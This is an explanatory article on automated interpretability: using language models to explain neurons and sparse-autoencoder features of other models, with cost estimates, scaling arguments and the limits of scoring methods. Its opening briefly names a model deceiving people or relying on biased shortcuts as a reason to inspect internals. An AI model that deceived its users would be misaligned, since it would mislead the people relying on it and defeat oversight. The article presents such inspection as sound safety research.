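# The limits of automated interpretability: cost, human-readable explanations and the size of the explaining model

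## What is automated interpretability?

Automated interpretability is the use of one language model to explain the internal parts of another. A language model learns to predict text by adjusting a very large set of numbers. Nobody chooses those numbers or knows in advance what they will do, and interpretability research tries to find out. The motive is partly safety, because a model's answers may not show that it relies on a biased shortcut or is deceiving someone, and researchers would like to be able to check by examining its internal parts.

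For years researchers did this by hand. They picked one small part of a network, read the texts that activated it, and guessed at the pattern. Nobody can do that hundreds of thousands of times. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, May 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to write a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 also graded the explanations. Most later work divides the task into the same three roles. The subject model is the model being explained, the explainer writes the explanations, and the scorer uses each explanation to make predictions, which researchers use to judge how good the explanation is.

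### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's list separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts that total into a probability for each possible next token.

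The neurons are in the MLPs. Each one combines its inputs into a single number per token, called its activation. A high activation means that the token, in its context, matches what the neuron responds to. When the activation is near zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing at that token. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

### How the pipeline works

An example from a later project makes the steps easier to follow. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a unit that responds to positions in American football. ("Unit" covers any single item up for explanation, whether a neuron or something else.)

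Researchers first run the subject model over a large body of text and record every activation. The OpenAI study used 60,000 random excerpts from the subject's training data, each 64 tokens long, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). Across all the neurons, that comes to more than a trillion activations, nearly all of which the explainer is never shown. For each neuron, the pipeline keeps the five excerpts that contain its highest activations. For the football unit, one excerpt might be "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had his boss", with the high activations on "tight end", and another might mention a tackle and a guard.

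Next the explainer reads these texts with their activations and looks for what the texts have in common. Bills and colleagues put each token on its own line with its activation beside it, which is hard for a person to read and uses many tokens. Lee and colleagues left the text as ordinary prose and pointed out only the most active words. Their prompts were around half the length or less, and the explanations from GPT-3.5 improved, while those from GPT-4 stayed about as good as before. Paulo and colleagues also use ordinary prose, and give the explainer 40 short texts where Bills and colleagues gave it five. With all of these layouts, the explainer has to answer briefly. For the football unit, the answer is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position".

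That sentence is a guess, which the rest of the pipeline tests. A fresh copy of a model receives the explanation and some new text, but not the true activations, and predicts how active the unit will be at each token. A scorer that works this way is called a simulator. Given the Gronkowski sentence, a good simulator would predict high activations for "tight" and "end" and near zero everywhere else. The pipeline then compares the predicted activations with the real ones.

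The choice of test texts matters because most units are inactive on most text. A handful of random excerpts would often contain no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore based each score on ten excerpts, five that contain top activations and five drawn at random, according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023).

### What OpenAI found in GPT-2 XL

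GPT-4 produced an explanation for all 307,200 neurons. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 percent of the neurons. OpenAI also said that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 didn't understand many of the interesting ones.

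OpenAI wrote that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on the study, gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10. When Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise on a random sample of neurons from every layer, with GPT-4 as explainer and a weaker model as simulator, the average was about 0.12. These scores are correlations, and squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction can account for. That share is 64 percent for a score of 0.8 but under 2 percent for a score of 0.12, so a typical explanation was nearly useless for predicting what its neuron would do.

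When a score is low, the explainer may have missed a pattern, or the neuron may have had no simple pattern to find. Bills and colleagues had one piece of evidence for the second possibility. They searched layer 10 for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain well. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored 0.718 on average. The same explainer scored far lower on single neurons, though some of the gain arose because the search adjusted each direction to raise this score.

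### From neurons to features

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a very small language model, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that web browsers send to servers) and Korean text. No short phrase covers all four, and a phrase that names only one leaves out the other three.

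The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition. A model may need to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern spread over many neurons and lets the patterns overlap. This carries little risk of confusion because only a few concepts are relevant at any one token. Bricken and colleagues also found a reason for neurons to be polysemantic even without superposition. Suppose that a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and that text comes in four equally common types, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron comes on for only one type, the model can predict the next token with certainty for that type but must split its probability among three tokens for the others. Its average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is then ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron comes on for two types, the model always splits its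 probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the neuron with two meanings.

If concepts are patterns over neurons, the obvious step is to look for the patterns and explain those. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the subject model. It learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations **x** as a sum of a few of them:

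**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

Here **b** is a constant, each **d** is a direction in the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. The f's are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero for any given token. This is because training penalizes both the error in the copy and the total size of the f's, so an entry's f stays at zero unless the entry noticeably improves the copy. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and its f is the feature's activation, so a feature can go through the same pipeline as a neuron.

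Bricken and colleagues turned the 512 neurons of their small model into 4,096 features. One of these responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. Anyone examining only the neurons would have missed it, since the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. To see whether the typical feature was also clearer than the typical neuron, one author rated a sample of both without knowing which was which. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form even a guess. The sample was small and the rater was an author, but features were also clearer than neurons in an automated test that used Anthropic's model Claude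 as both explainer and scorer.

Larger models yield a great many features. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports 16 million from that one model.

Recent work suggests that neurons are more useful units of analysis than researchers had come to think. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of parts that accounts for how a Llama model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons were enough, roughly as few as when they used SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing its activations. In the later layers of the models they examined, features that match a single neuron often accounted for at least half of all feature activity. They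 also found that a neuron is about as easy to interpret as a learned feature at its highest activations, while its polysemanticity appears at weaker ones. So a neuron's top few texts can suggest one clear meaning even when no short description covers everything the neuron does.

### Three ways to score an explanation

OpenAI's grading method is still in use, but so are two cheaper ones, which Paulo and colleagues' research group, EleutherAI, described in July 2024. Both use the explanation to sort texts into those that activate the unit and those that do not.

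The simulation score, the original measure, is the correlation between a unit's true activations and those a simulator predicts from the explanation. A perfect prediction scores 1 and chance scores 0. When Paulo and colleagues gave the simulator explanations of other features, the median score was −0.02.

The detection score tests predictions about whole texts instead of individual tokens. The scorer reads the explanation and several texts, then predicts which texts activate the unit. The score is the share of correct predictions, with activating and non-activating texts weighted equally. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and explanations from the wrong feature had a median score of 0.51.

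For the fuzzing score, the scorer again judges several texts, but some words in each are marked, and it must decide whether those words are the ones that activate the unit. The marks are correct in some texts and wrong in others. Chance is again 0.5, and explanations from the wrong feature again scored 0.51.

The football unit shows how the two newer tests differ: detection tests whether an explanation picks out the right kind of text, and fuzzing tests whether it picks out the right words. For detection, the scorer gets five texts: the Gronkowski sentence, one that mentions a defensive end from Louisiana State University, one that lists a tackle and a guard, one about *The Lord of the Rings* and one about advertising. According to the answer key, the unit is active only on the Gronkowski text and the one with the tackle and guard. A scorer that takes the explanation to mean any football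 position will wrongly include the defensive end, and one that takes it to mean only tight ends will wrongly leave out the tackle and guard. Either way, it gets four out of five. In the fuzzing version, "tight end" is correctly marked in the Gronkowski text, but "about" and "men" are wrongly marked in a sentence about offensive line coaches. A scorer that went by topic alone would wrongly accept the second text because it is about football.

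Scores from the three tests are not interchangeable. Paulo and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as both explainer and scorer, and obtained median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing, 0.74 for detection and 0.29 for simulation on features of the same SAE. They also tested neurons from the same subject model, counting a neuron as active at a token only if it was among the 32 strongest there. The neurons scored 0.62 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, much nearer to chance. The test texts came from every level of activation, from weak to strong, and Shabalin and Piotrowski would expect neurons to do worse on such a range.

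In all of these methods, the explainer learns about a unit from texts. Another approach gives a model the activations themselves. Paulo and colleagues mention an early form that needs no separate explainer. Researchers put a placeholder word in a prompt, insert the feature into the subject model's residual stream at that word, and ask the model what the word means.

In 2023, OpenAI said that its procedure took a great deal of computing, even though GPT-2 XL was a small model by the standards of the day. It also said that some neurons might behave in ways too complicated for a short description, or stand for concepts that people "don't understand or have words for". But it expected explanations to improve as the models writing them did. Evidence can help to show how much computing it takes to explain every part of a model, how much of what those parts do can be put into words that people understand,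 and whether a more capable explainer writes better explanations.

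## How much does it cost to explain every part of a model?

To explain a whole model, researchers run it once over a body of text and then explain and score every unit. Together these steps cost

total cost = R + N × (tₑpₑ + tₛpₛ)

where R is the cost of running the subject model and N is the number of units. For each unit, the explainer processes tₑ tokens at a price of pₑ per token, and the scorer processes tₛ tokens at pₛ. Larger models cost more per token, because a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, so an exact bill counts them separately. (An activation-reading explainer describes one activation at a time, so its bill depends on how many activations someone wants described.)

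One run of the subject model gives the activations of all its neurons, so the sum includes R only once but everything in the brackets N times. With hundreds of thousands of neurons, the second part of the sum is usually much larger than the first, and most of it usually comes from scoring.

### The price of a score

Paulo and colleagues counted the tokens a scorer needs to test one explanation on 100 texts. They worked out the cost of doing this for 100,000 features with two scorers, the open model Llama 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of 2024.

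| Scoring method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

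Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token, and in the token-by-token version the scorer writes out each one. Bills and colleagues also had a faster version that gets all the predictions from a single pass, but it needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt. The companies that sell access to the leading closed models do not provide those probabilities, so anyone who wants simulation scores from such a model has to pay for the token-by-token version.

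With the same scorer, the slow simulation method costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues think a fair comparison would show a larger gap. Llama and Claude gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude gave higher simulation scores, so a researcher could use Llama for detection and fuzzing but might want Claude for simulation. Simulation would then cost about 370 times as much as detection.

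Much of the cost of detection comes from repeated input. The scorer judges five texts at a time, so 100 texts take 20 calls, and every call repeats the instructions and worked examples. The repeated part makes up 11,900 of the 17,000 input tokens. If a provider stored it and charged nothing to reuse it, the cost would fall by more than two-thirds. A cheaper test replaces the full-sized scorer with a small embedding model, which turns the explanation and the texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Paulo and colleagues estimate that this test costs $50 per 100,000 features and suggest using it first to separate the clearly bad explanations from the rest.

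### The price of an explanation

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations costs $200 per million features, which looks too low. Their explainer reads 40 texts of 32 tokens each, or 1,280 tokens per feature. All of their Llama prices for scoring work out to about $0.34 per million tokens, and at that rate the texts would cost about $435 per million features, before counting any instructions. At $0.15 per million tokens, the input price of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, the same texts would cost $192, so the estimate may be based on a similar price.

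If this is an error, it makes little difference to the total. Even at $1,000 per million features, writing the explanations would cost about a sixth as much as testing them by detection.

The cost of testing explanations depends heavily on the number of test texts. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. For Claude, it listed a price of $3,400 per million features for writing the explanations and $2,540 for testing them by detection, but the detection price covered only five texts per feature. With 100 texts per feature, detection with Claude would cost more than $80,000 for the 1.5 million features. Five texts are enough for a rough average over many features but too few to judge any one of them well.

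Explaining can also cost more than scoring when the explainer is a more expensive model than the scorer. In 2023, Lee and colleagues paid about $200 per thousand neurons for explanations from GPT-4 and $80 for simulation and scoring with a version of GPT-3.5. Those sums covered five prompt layouts, so each layout cost roughly $40 for explanation and $16 for simulation and scoring. At that rate, explaining and scoring all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL with one layout would have cost about $17,000.

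More recently, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports costs of $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini and up to $0.13 with a frontier model. Its agent uses about 17,000 tokens per feature and costs 34 times as much as writing one explanation in a single call. A single call per feature with GPT-4o mini therefore costs about $180 per million features, much the same as in 2024. Detection on 100 texts also takes about 17,000 tokens, so with a frontier scorer it might cost as much as $13,000 per 100,000 features, more than double the 2024 figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Explanations have become much cheaper than they were with GPT-4 in 2023, but mainly when a small model is used.

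Costs like these still constrain small research groups. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes a project that trained several small models. Because of the money and time involved, the researchers used GPT-4o mini to explain and simulate the neurons of only one of them.

Time can be as much of an obstacle as money. On one GPU (the kind of chip that runs these models), EleutherAI needed 3.1 seconds to write an explanation, 4.3 seconds to test it by detection on five texts, and 74 seconds to test it by simulation on five texts. At that rate, explaining a million features one after another would take 36 days, and testing the explanations by simulation would take more than two years. Simulation was slow partly because the software forced the scorer to answer in a fixed format.

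### When running the subject model is the larger cost

R is small for neurons but not always for SAE features. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) timed each stage of their pipeline and priced GPU time at $1 per hour, near the bottom of the market. They ran Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 239,616 neurons, over about 2.3 billion tokens to find the texts that activate each neuron most strongly. This took 185 GPU-hours, or $0.77 per thousand neurons. The same search for an SAE with 16,384 features took 524 GPU-hours, or $32 per thousand features.

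Writing the descriptions cost about $2.35 per thousand. Testing them cost about $30 per thousand, mostly for GPU time, because the tests run the subject model again on new text and because the set-up was, as the researchers acknowledge, inefficient. Finding examples therefore made up about 2 percent of the total cost for neurons but about half for features, because the code recorded all the model's neurons in one run but the features of only one layer. A larger dictionary of 65,536 features, also for one layer, took only a little longer, which lowered the cost of finding examples to $9.49 per thousand. The researchers plan to record several dictionaries in one run, which should lower it further.

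### How the cost grows with the model

The number of parameters in a language model is roughly proportional to its depth (the number of layers) times the square of its width (the length of the list of numbers that it keeps for each token). Suppose that depth grows in proportion to width. Parameters P then grow as the cube of the width. Each layer has a fixed number of neurons per unit of width, so the total number of neurons grows as depth times width, which is the square of the width. Put together, this gives

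N ∝ P^(2/3)

A model with 1,000 times as many parameters has only 100 times as many neurons.

If the explainer and scorer stay the same and process the same number of tokens per neuron, the cost of explaining and scoring also grows as P^(2/3). In that case R becomes more important in larger models, since the cost of running the subject over a fixed amount of text grows as P. But if the explainer and scorer have to be as large as the subject, each neuron costs P times as much and the total grows as

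P × P^(2/3) = P^(5/3)

The computation needed for training grows faster than this. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* gives the usual approximation that training takes 6PD operations, where D is the number of training tokens. Compute-optimal training, which gets the lowest loss from a given amount of computation, increases D roughly in proportion to P, so the computation grows roughly as P². Even with an explainer as large as the subject, explaining every neuron therefore takes less computation relative to training as models grow. For a model 1,000 times larger, explaining takes 100,000 times as much computation and training takes a million times as much, so the ratio of explaining to training falls to a tenth of what it was.

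Several of the assumptions behind this result are, if anything, pessimistic. Developers have tended to add width faster than depth, which slows the growth in neurons. If depth did not grow at all, the exponent for neurons would be 1/2 instead of 2/3. Llama 3.1 8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but only one and a half times as many neurons (458,752). Developers can also spend a training budget on more text instead of a larger model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that model size and the number of tokens vary inversely when the amount of computation is fixed. A developer who trains a smaller model for longer therefore has fewer neurons to explain for the same money.

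The explainer also may not have to grow with the subject. In *New OpenAI paper*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that an explainer needs to be above some threshold of ability, and saw no obvious reason for that threshold to rise with the size of the subject. If so, a larger model has more neurons, but each one is no harder to explain. The exponent would then be 2/3 for explaining and scoring, and 1 for running the subject.

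The assumption about tokens is less safe. Paulo and colleagues give their explainer snippets that are 32 tokens long, and expect poor explanations of features that depend on longer stretches of text. They say that explaining those features would require showing fewer examples or paying for a much more powerful explainer. If larger models have more such units, the number of tokens per unit will rise too.

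The most doubtful assumption is that the units are neurons. A model's design fixes how many neurons it has, but researchers choose how many features to put in a dictionary. Paulo and colleagues explained a dictionary of 262,000 features for single layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so there were about 18 features per neuron. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that larger models in a series of OpenAI models built like GPT-4 need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

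If the number of features must grow as P^a, the total compute needed to explain them with a full-sized explainer grows as P^(1+a). This is the same rate as the compute for compute-optimal training when a is 1, and a faster rate when a is more than 1. Gao and colleagues' result makes it likely that a is above zero, but whether it is above 1 depends on how much of the model's activity the dictionary is supposed to capture.

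### A model with 6.55 million neurons

A model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and four neurons per unit of width in each layer has 6.55 million neurons. It has about 320 billion parameters by the usual formula (12 times the depth times the square of the width). The table applies the prices above to this model. The first row scales up the 361 GPU-hours that Puri and colleagues needed to search 2.3 billion tokens with Llama 3.1 8B, assuming that the time grows with the number of parameters.

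| Job | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Running the subject model over 2.3 billion tokens | $15,000 |
| Writing explanations with Llama 70B | $3,000 |
| Detection scoring with Llama 70B | $39,000 |
| Fuzzing scoring with Llama 70B | $44,000 |
| Detection scoring with a frontier model, 2026 prices | up to $850,000 |
| Token-by-token simulation with Llama 70B | $1.2 million |
| Token-by-token simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $14 million |

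For comparison, compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, which for this model means about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An A100, the type of GPU that Puri and colleagues used, can sustain perhaps 125 trillion operations per second, so at $1 per hour the training would cost about $28 million. Using Llama 70B to explain every neuron and test the explanations by detection would add about 0.2 percent to that cost. Testing them by simulation with Claude would add about 50 percent. A company that can afford to train such a model can therefore also afford to explain all its neurons, if it accepts the cheaper tests.

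### Training the dictionaries

The picture changes when the units are features, because someone has to train the dictionaries first. Price lists for explanations leave this out.

OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 covers one layer, and Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens. For each token, training compares the layer's activations with every feature, which takes about two operations per feature per activation dimension. The later steps involve only the few active features. Gao and colleagues wrote code to skip the inactive ones, which in theory cuts the computation by up to a factor of six. The initial comparison then accounts for much of the remaining computation.

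For the 320-billion-parameter model, a dictionary of the same size trained on the same number of tokens would take at least 2 × 10²² operations, which is under 0.2 percent of the compute used to train the model. Training a dictionary for each of the model's 100 layers would raise that to about 17 percent, or nearly $5 million at the same GPU price. There would then be 1.6 billion features to explain, and detection scoring with Llama 70B would cost about $9 million more. Together, the dictionaries and the scoring would cost about half as much as training the model, whereas the cost for neurons was a fraction of 1 percent.

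Even this may not be enough. Gao and colleagues did not have the computing power to train their largest dictionary until it stopped improving. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

Larger dictionaries take more compute to train because the compute per token grows in proportion to the number of entries, n, and because training needs more tokens. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grows as about n^0.65. Total compute therefore grows as about n^1.65, so doubling the size of a dictionary roughly triples the compute needed to train it. They expect steeper growth for very large dictionaries, since otherwise the amount of training each entry receives would shrink towards zero.

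The returns, meanwhile, diminish. The conference version of the paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), fits the error L of a GPT-4 dictionary with the formula

L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the computation spent on the dictionary, as a fraction of what GPT-4's own training took. An error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activation. Spending 100 times as much reduces the second term by only about a third, and the first term stays whatever one spends. If the formula held that far, a dictionary that took as much computation as GPT-4 itself would still have an error of about 0.15.

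Some of the money also goes on the many features that stop activating altogether during training and so need no explanation. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Up to 90 percent of their features died without countermeasures, but only 7 percent died in the 16-million-feature dictionary, which used them. They point out that an Anthropic dictionary of 34 million features had only 12 million live ones.

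### Storing activations

Activations take up a lot of space. For the model in the example, the residual stream at one layer is a list of 16,384 numbers per token, or about 33 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Over 40 billion tokens, this comes to 1.3 petabytes (1.3 million gigabytes). Researchers can avoid storing the activations by training the dictionary as the subject model produces them, but then they have to run the model again for every new dictionary they want to try.

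Once the dictionary exists, storing its feature activations takes much less space, because nearly all of them are zero and only the others need recording. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports about 12 gigabytes per layer for some 16,000 transcoder features over 24 million tokens, where a full table would take nearly 800. The run that produced this data took about 5 GPU-hours. Neuron activations can't be stored as compactly, since most neurons have some activation on most tokens. Pipelines usually keep only the top texts for each neuron, so a researcher who later wants examples of weaker activations has to run the model again.

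### Finding examples of rare features

An explainer cannot describe a feature without texts that activate it, and some features rarely activate. Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens for dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on the layers of Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15 percent of the features in a layer never activated, and 30 percent activated fewer than 200 times.

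Some of these features were missing because Paulo and colleagues had cut their text into passages of 256 tokens, while the dictionaries had been trained on passages of 1,024. With 1,024-token passages, only 5 percent of the features never activated. With short passages from a different collection of text, closer to the one used in training, only 1 percent never activated, although 15 percent still activated fewer than 200 times. Choosing better text can therefore find many of the missing features at no extra cost.

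The wrong text can also cause errors that are harder to notice. Puri and colleagues cleaned their text by splitting it into sentences, which removed line breaks. One feature in their larger dictionary responds to line breaks, so their search found no real examples of it. The explainer received unrelated sentences instead and described the feature as "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values".

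The only way to get enough examples of truly rare features is to process more text. Suppose a feature activates on average once in 10 million tokens. If its activations are spread at random, there is a 37 percent chance that a sample of 10 million tokens contains none. Collecting 40 examples for the explainer and another 50 for the scorer takes about 900 million tokens. Running the 320-billion-parameter model on that much text would cost about $6,000 at the speeds Puri and colleagues measured. One run can supply examples for all the features, but a feature ten times rarer needs ten times as much text, which would cost nearly $60,000.

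Larger dictionaries make this worse, because their features tend to be more specific. In a dictionary of 16,000 features for the same Gemma model, only about 10 percent of features activated fewer than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, compared with 30 percent for the dictionary of 131,000. R therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the subject model, and it rises as features become rarer. This creates a trade-off between cost and safety, because a feature that activates once in 100 million tokens is among the most expensive to explain but might represent a rare and dangerous behavior.

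## What does a good score on an explanation show?

Detection and fuzzing cost far less than simulation, but they are useful only if their scores separate good explanations from bad ones. This matters because researchers compare scores to decide which explainers are better and which dictionaries are easier to explain.

### Why a score can be low

A low score has four possible causes. The unit may have no short description, or it may have one that the explainer missed. The scorer may have applied a correct description badly, or the sample of texts may have been unrepresentative by chance.

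Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that has no short description. It causes the model to produce words connected with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern in common, and its detection score is only 0.6. An explainer can also miss a pattern, for instance by describing the topic of the texts when the active words share a prefix. The scorer needs some ability too. When Paulo and colleagues used a smaller one, scores fell even on detection and fuzzing, which are fairly simple tasks. The random choice of texts can matter even more. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues explained and scored one feature five times with different random texts. The five explanations were nearly identical, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

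We cannot tell from the score alone which of these has happened, although each calls for a different remedy: a new dictionary, a better explainer, a better scorer or more test texts. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate faults in the features from faults in the explanations by asking people to inspect them. Their tool shows an expert the texts that activate a feature, three explanations by different models, and each one's scores. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each judged between 138 and 168 items by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

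Depending on the expert, 45 to 51 percent of the features were judged to be well explained. The experts labelled another 43 to 46 percent "noisy activation", meaning that the texts had no visible pattern in common. Only 5 to 9 percent had a pattern that the explanations missed. A better explainer could help with those, but not with features that really are noisy.

These shares are rough. Kim and colleagues compared judgments of 233 features with labels that one of them had settled on with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's 0.23 to 0.29. The experts did blame noise more often than a missed pattern, 61 times to 20, which agrees with the direction of the totals. But the tool had picked out hard cases for them, and they spent only about a minute on each. One expert rejected the explanation "missing" because few of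 the texts seemed to match it, then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. Some features that look noisy may have a pattern that takes longer than a minute to see.

### Why a score can be too high

Kim and colleagues also classified the features by score alone, using their tool's default thresholds. They found that this labeled 58 percent of the noisy features as well explained and only 10 percent as noisy, while the experts identified 67 to 87 percent as noisy. A score above the threshold therefore didn't guarantee that a person would see a pattern.

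An explanation can also get a good score even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron from OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL that activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score on the ten test excerpts. The five with top activations all contain "stop", so the explanation predicts them correctly. The other five are random and unlikely to include a sentence such as "the bus stop is closed", where the explanation would wrongly predict an activation.

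Recall and precision separate these kinds of error. Recall is the share of a unit's activations that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of the explanation's predicted activations that occur. The broad explanation of the "stop" neuron has high recall and low precision, and OpenAI's score depends mostly on recall.

Huang and colleagues worked out how easily a precision error escapes. Suppose that a neuron activates only on "2000" and that the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If a share p of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is

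1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", that chance is about 0.5 percent. The other 99.5 percent of the time, an explanation that is wrong about half of what it covers can get a perfect score.

Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow, because features become more specific and a broad explanation then covers more cases where the feature is inactive. Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator was too expensive for them, so they instead used a program that describes a feature by the word sequences that activate it. Detection has the same weakness when its non-activating texts are random, and Paulo and colleagues say that the choice of these texts still needs work.

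A test that uses only the most strongly activating texts can also miss that an explanation is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that explainers shown only those texts write narrower explanations, which do well on strongly activating texts and worse on weakly activating ones.

Other faults cannot appear in the score of any single feature. One of Kim and colleagues' experts compared two features that activate on words beginning with "sta". The first activates on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which is the only word that activates the second. Each explanation was accurate for its own feature, so neither score would show that the dictionary had divided the words arbitrarily.

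### Errors in the best explanations of GPT-2 XL

To test how reliable high scores are, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence around each one, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated. They then searched a large body of text for passages that did activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those passages fit the explanation. Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary language is precise enough for such explanations, and they left out the ambiguous cases.

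On average, a neuron activated on 64 percent of the phrases that fit its explanation, and only 50 percent of the phrases that activated it fit the explanation. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", activated in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not in one about Thursday. The explanations did contain information about their neurons, since they scored 0.56 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while explanations paired with random neurons scored zero. But among the 300, explanations with higher simulation scores did not have fewer errors (the correlation was −0.1). All the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship would be hard to detect in such a narrow range.

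Huang and colleagues' test was stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. It counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI had said that an explanation scoring 0.8 covers most of a neuron's strongest activity. Part of the gap therefore comes from weak activations the explanations were never meant to cover. Someone who wants to know everything a neuron responds to would still be misled about half the time.

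A second experiment tested whether the neurons affect what the model does. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. Researchers can run the model on that prompt while replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to 2001.

Huang and colleagues made swaps of this kind in groups of neurons whose explanations mention numbers, verbs, times or places, which make up 27 percent of all the explanations. The tasks included changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. On most of them, swapping the neurons with the best-scoring explanations changed the answer no more often than swapping random neurons. Swapping the number neurons had more effect than swapping random ones, but much less than swapping neurons that the researchers picked by measuring which activations tracked the concept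 most closely. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that tracked a concept best produced about 80 percent of the effect. So some neurons do matter for these concepts, but the explanations were little help in finding them.

The pipeline's explanations describe what activates a neuron, and the scoring doesn't check what the neuron does afterwards. Paulo and colleagues propose a separate intervention score to measure this. They alter a feature while the subject model generates text, then measure how much the resulting text raises a scorer's estimate of the explanation's probability. In Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so some features that seem inexplicable from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. Anyone who plans to edit a model needs evidence about a feature's effects, even if the explanation of its activations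 scores well.

### Do scores agree with people and with each other?

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 explanations against 700 texts, with at least five texts for each explanation. Ratings ran from 1, for an explanation unrelated to the text, to 4, for one that describes which tokens are active. The researchers then used a rank correlation to compare the order of the explanations by human rating with their order by each score. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

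| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
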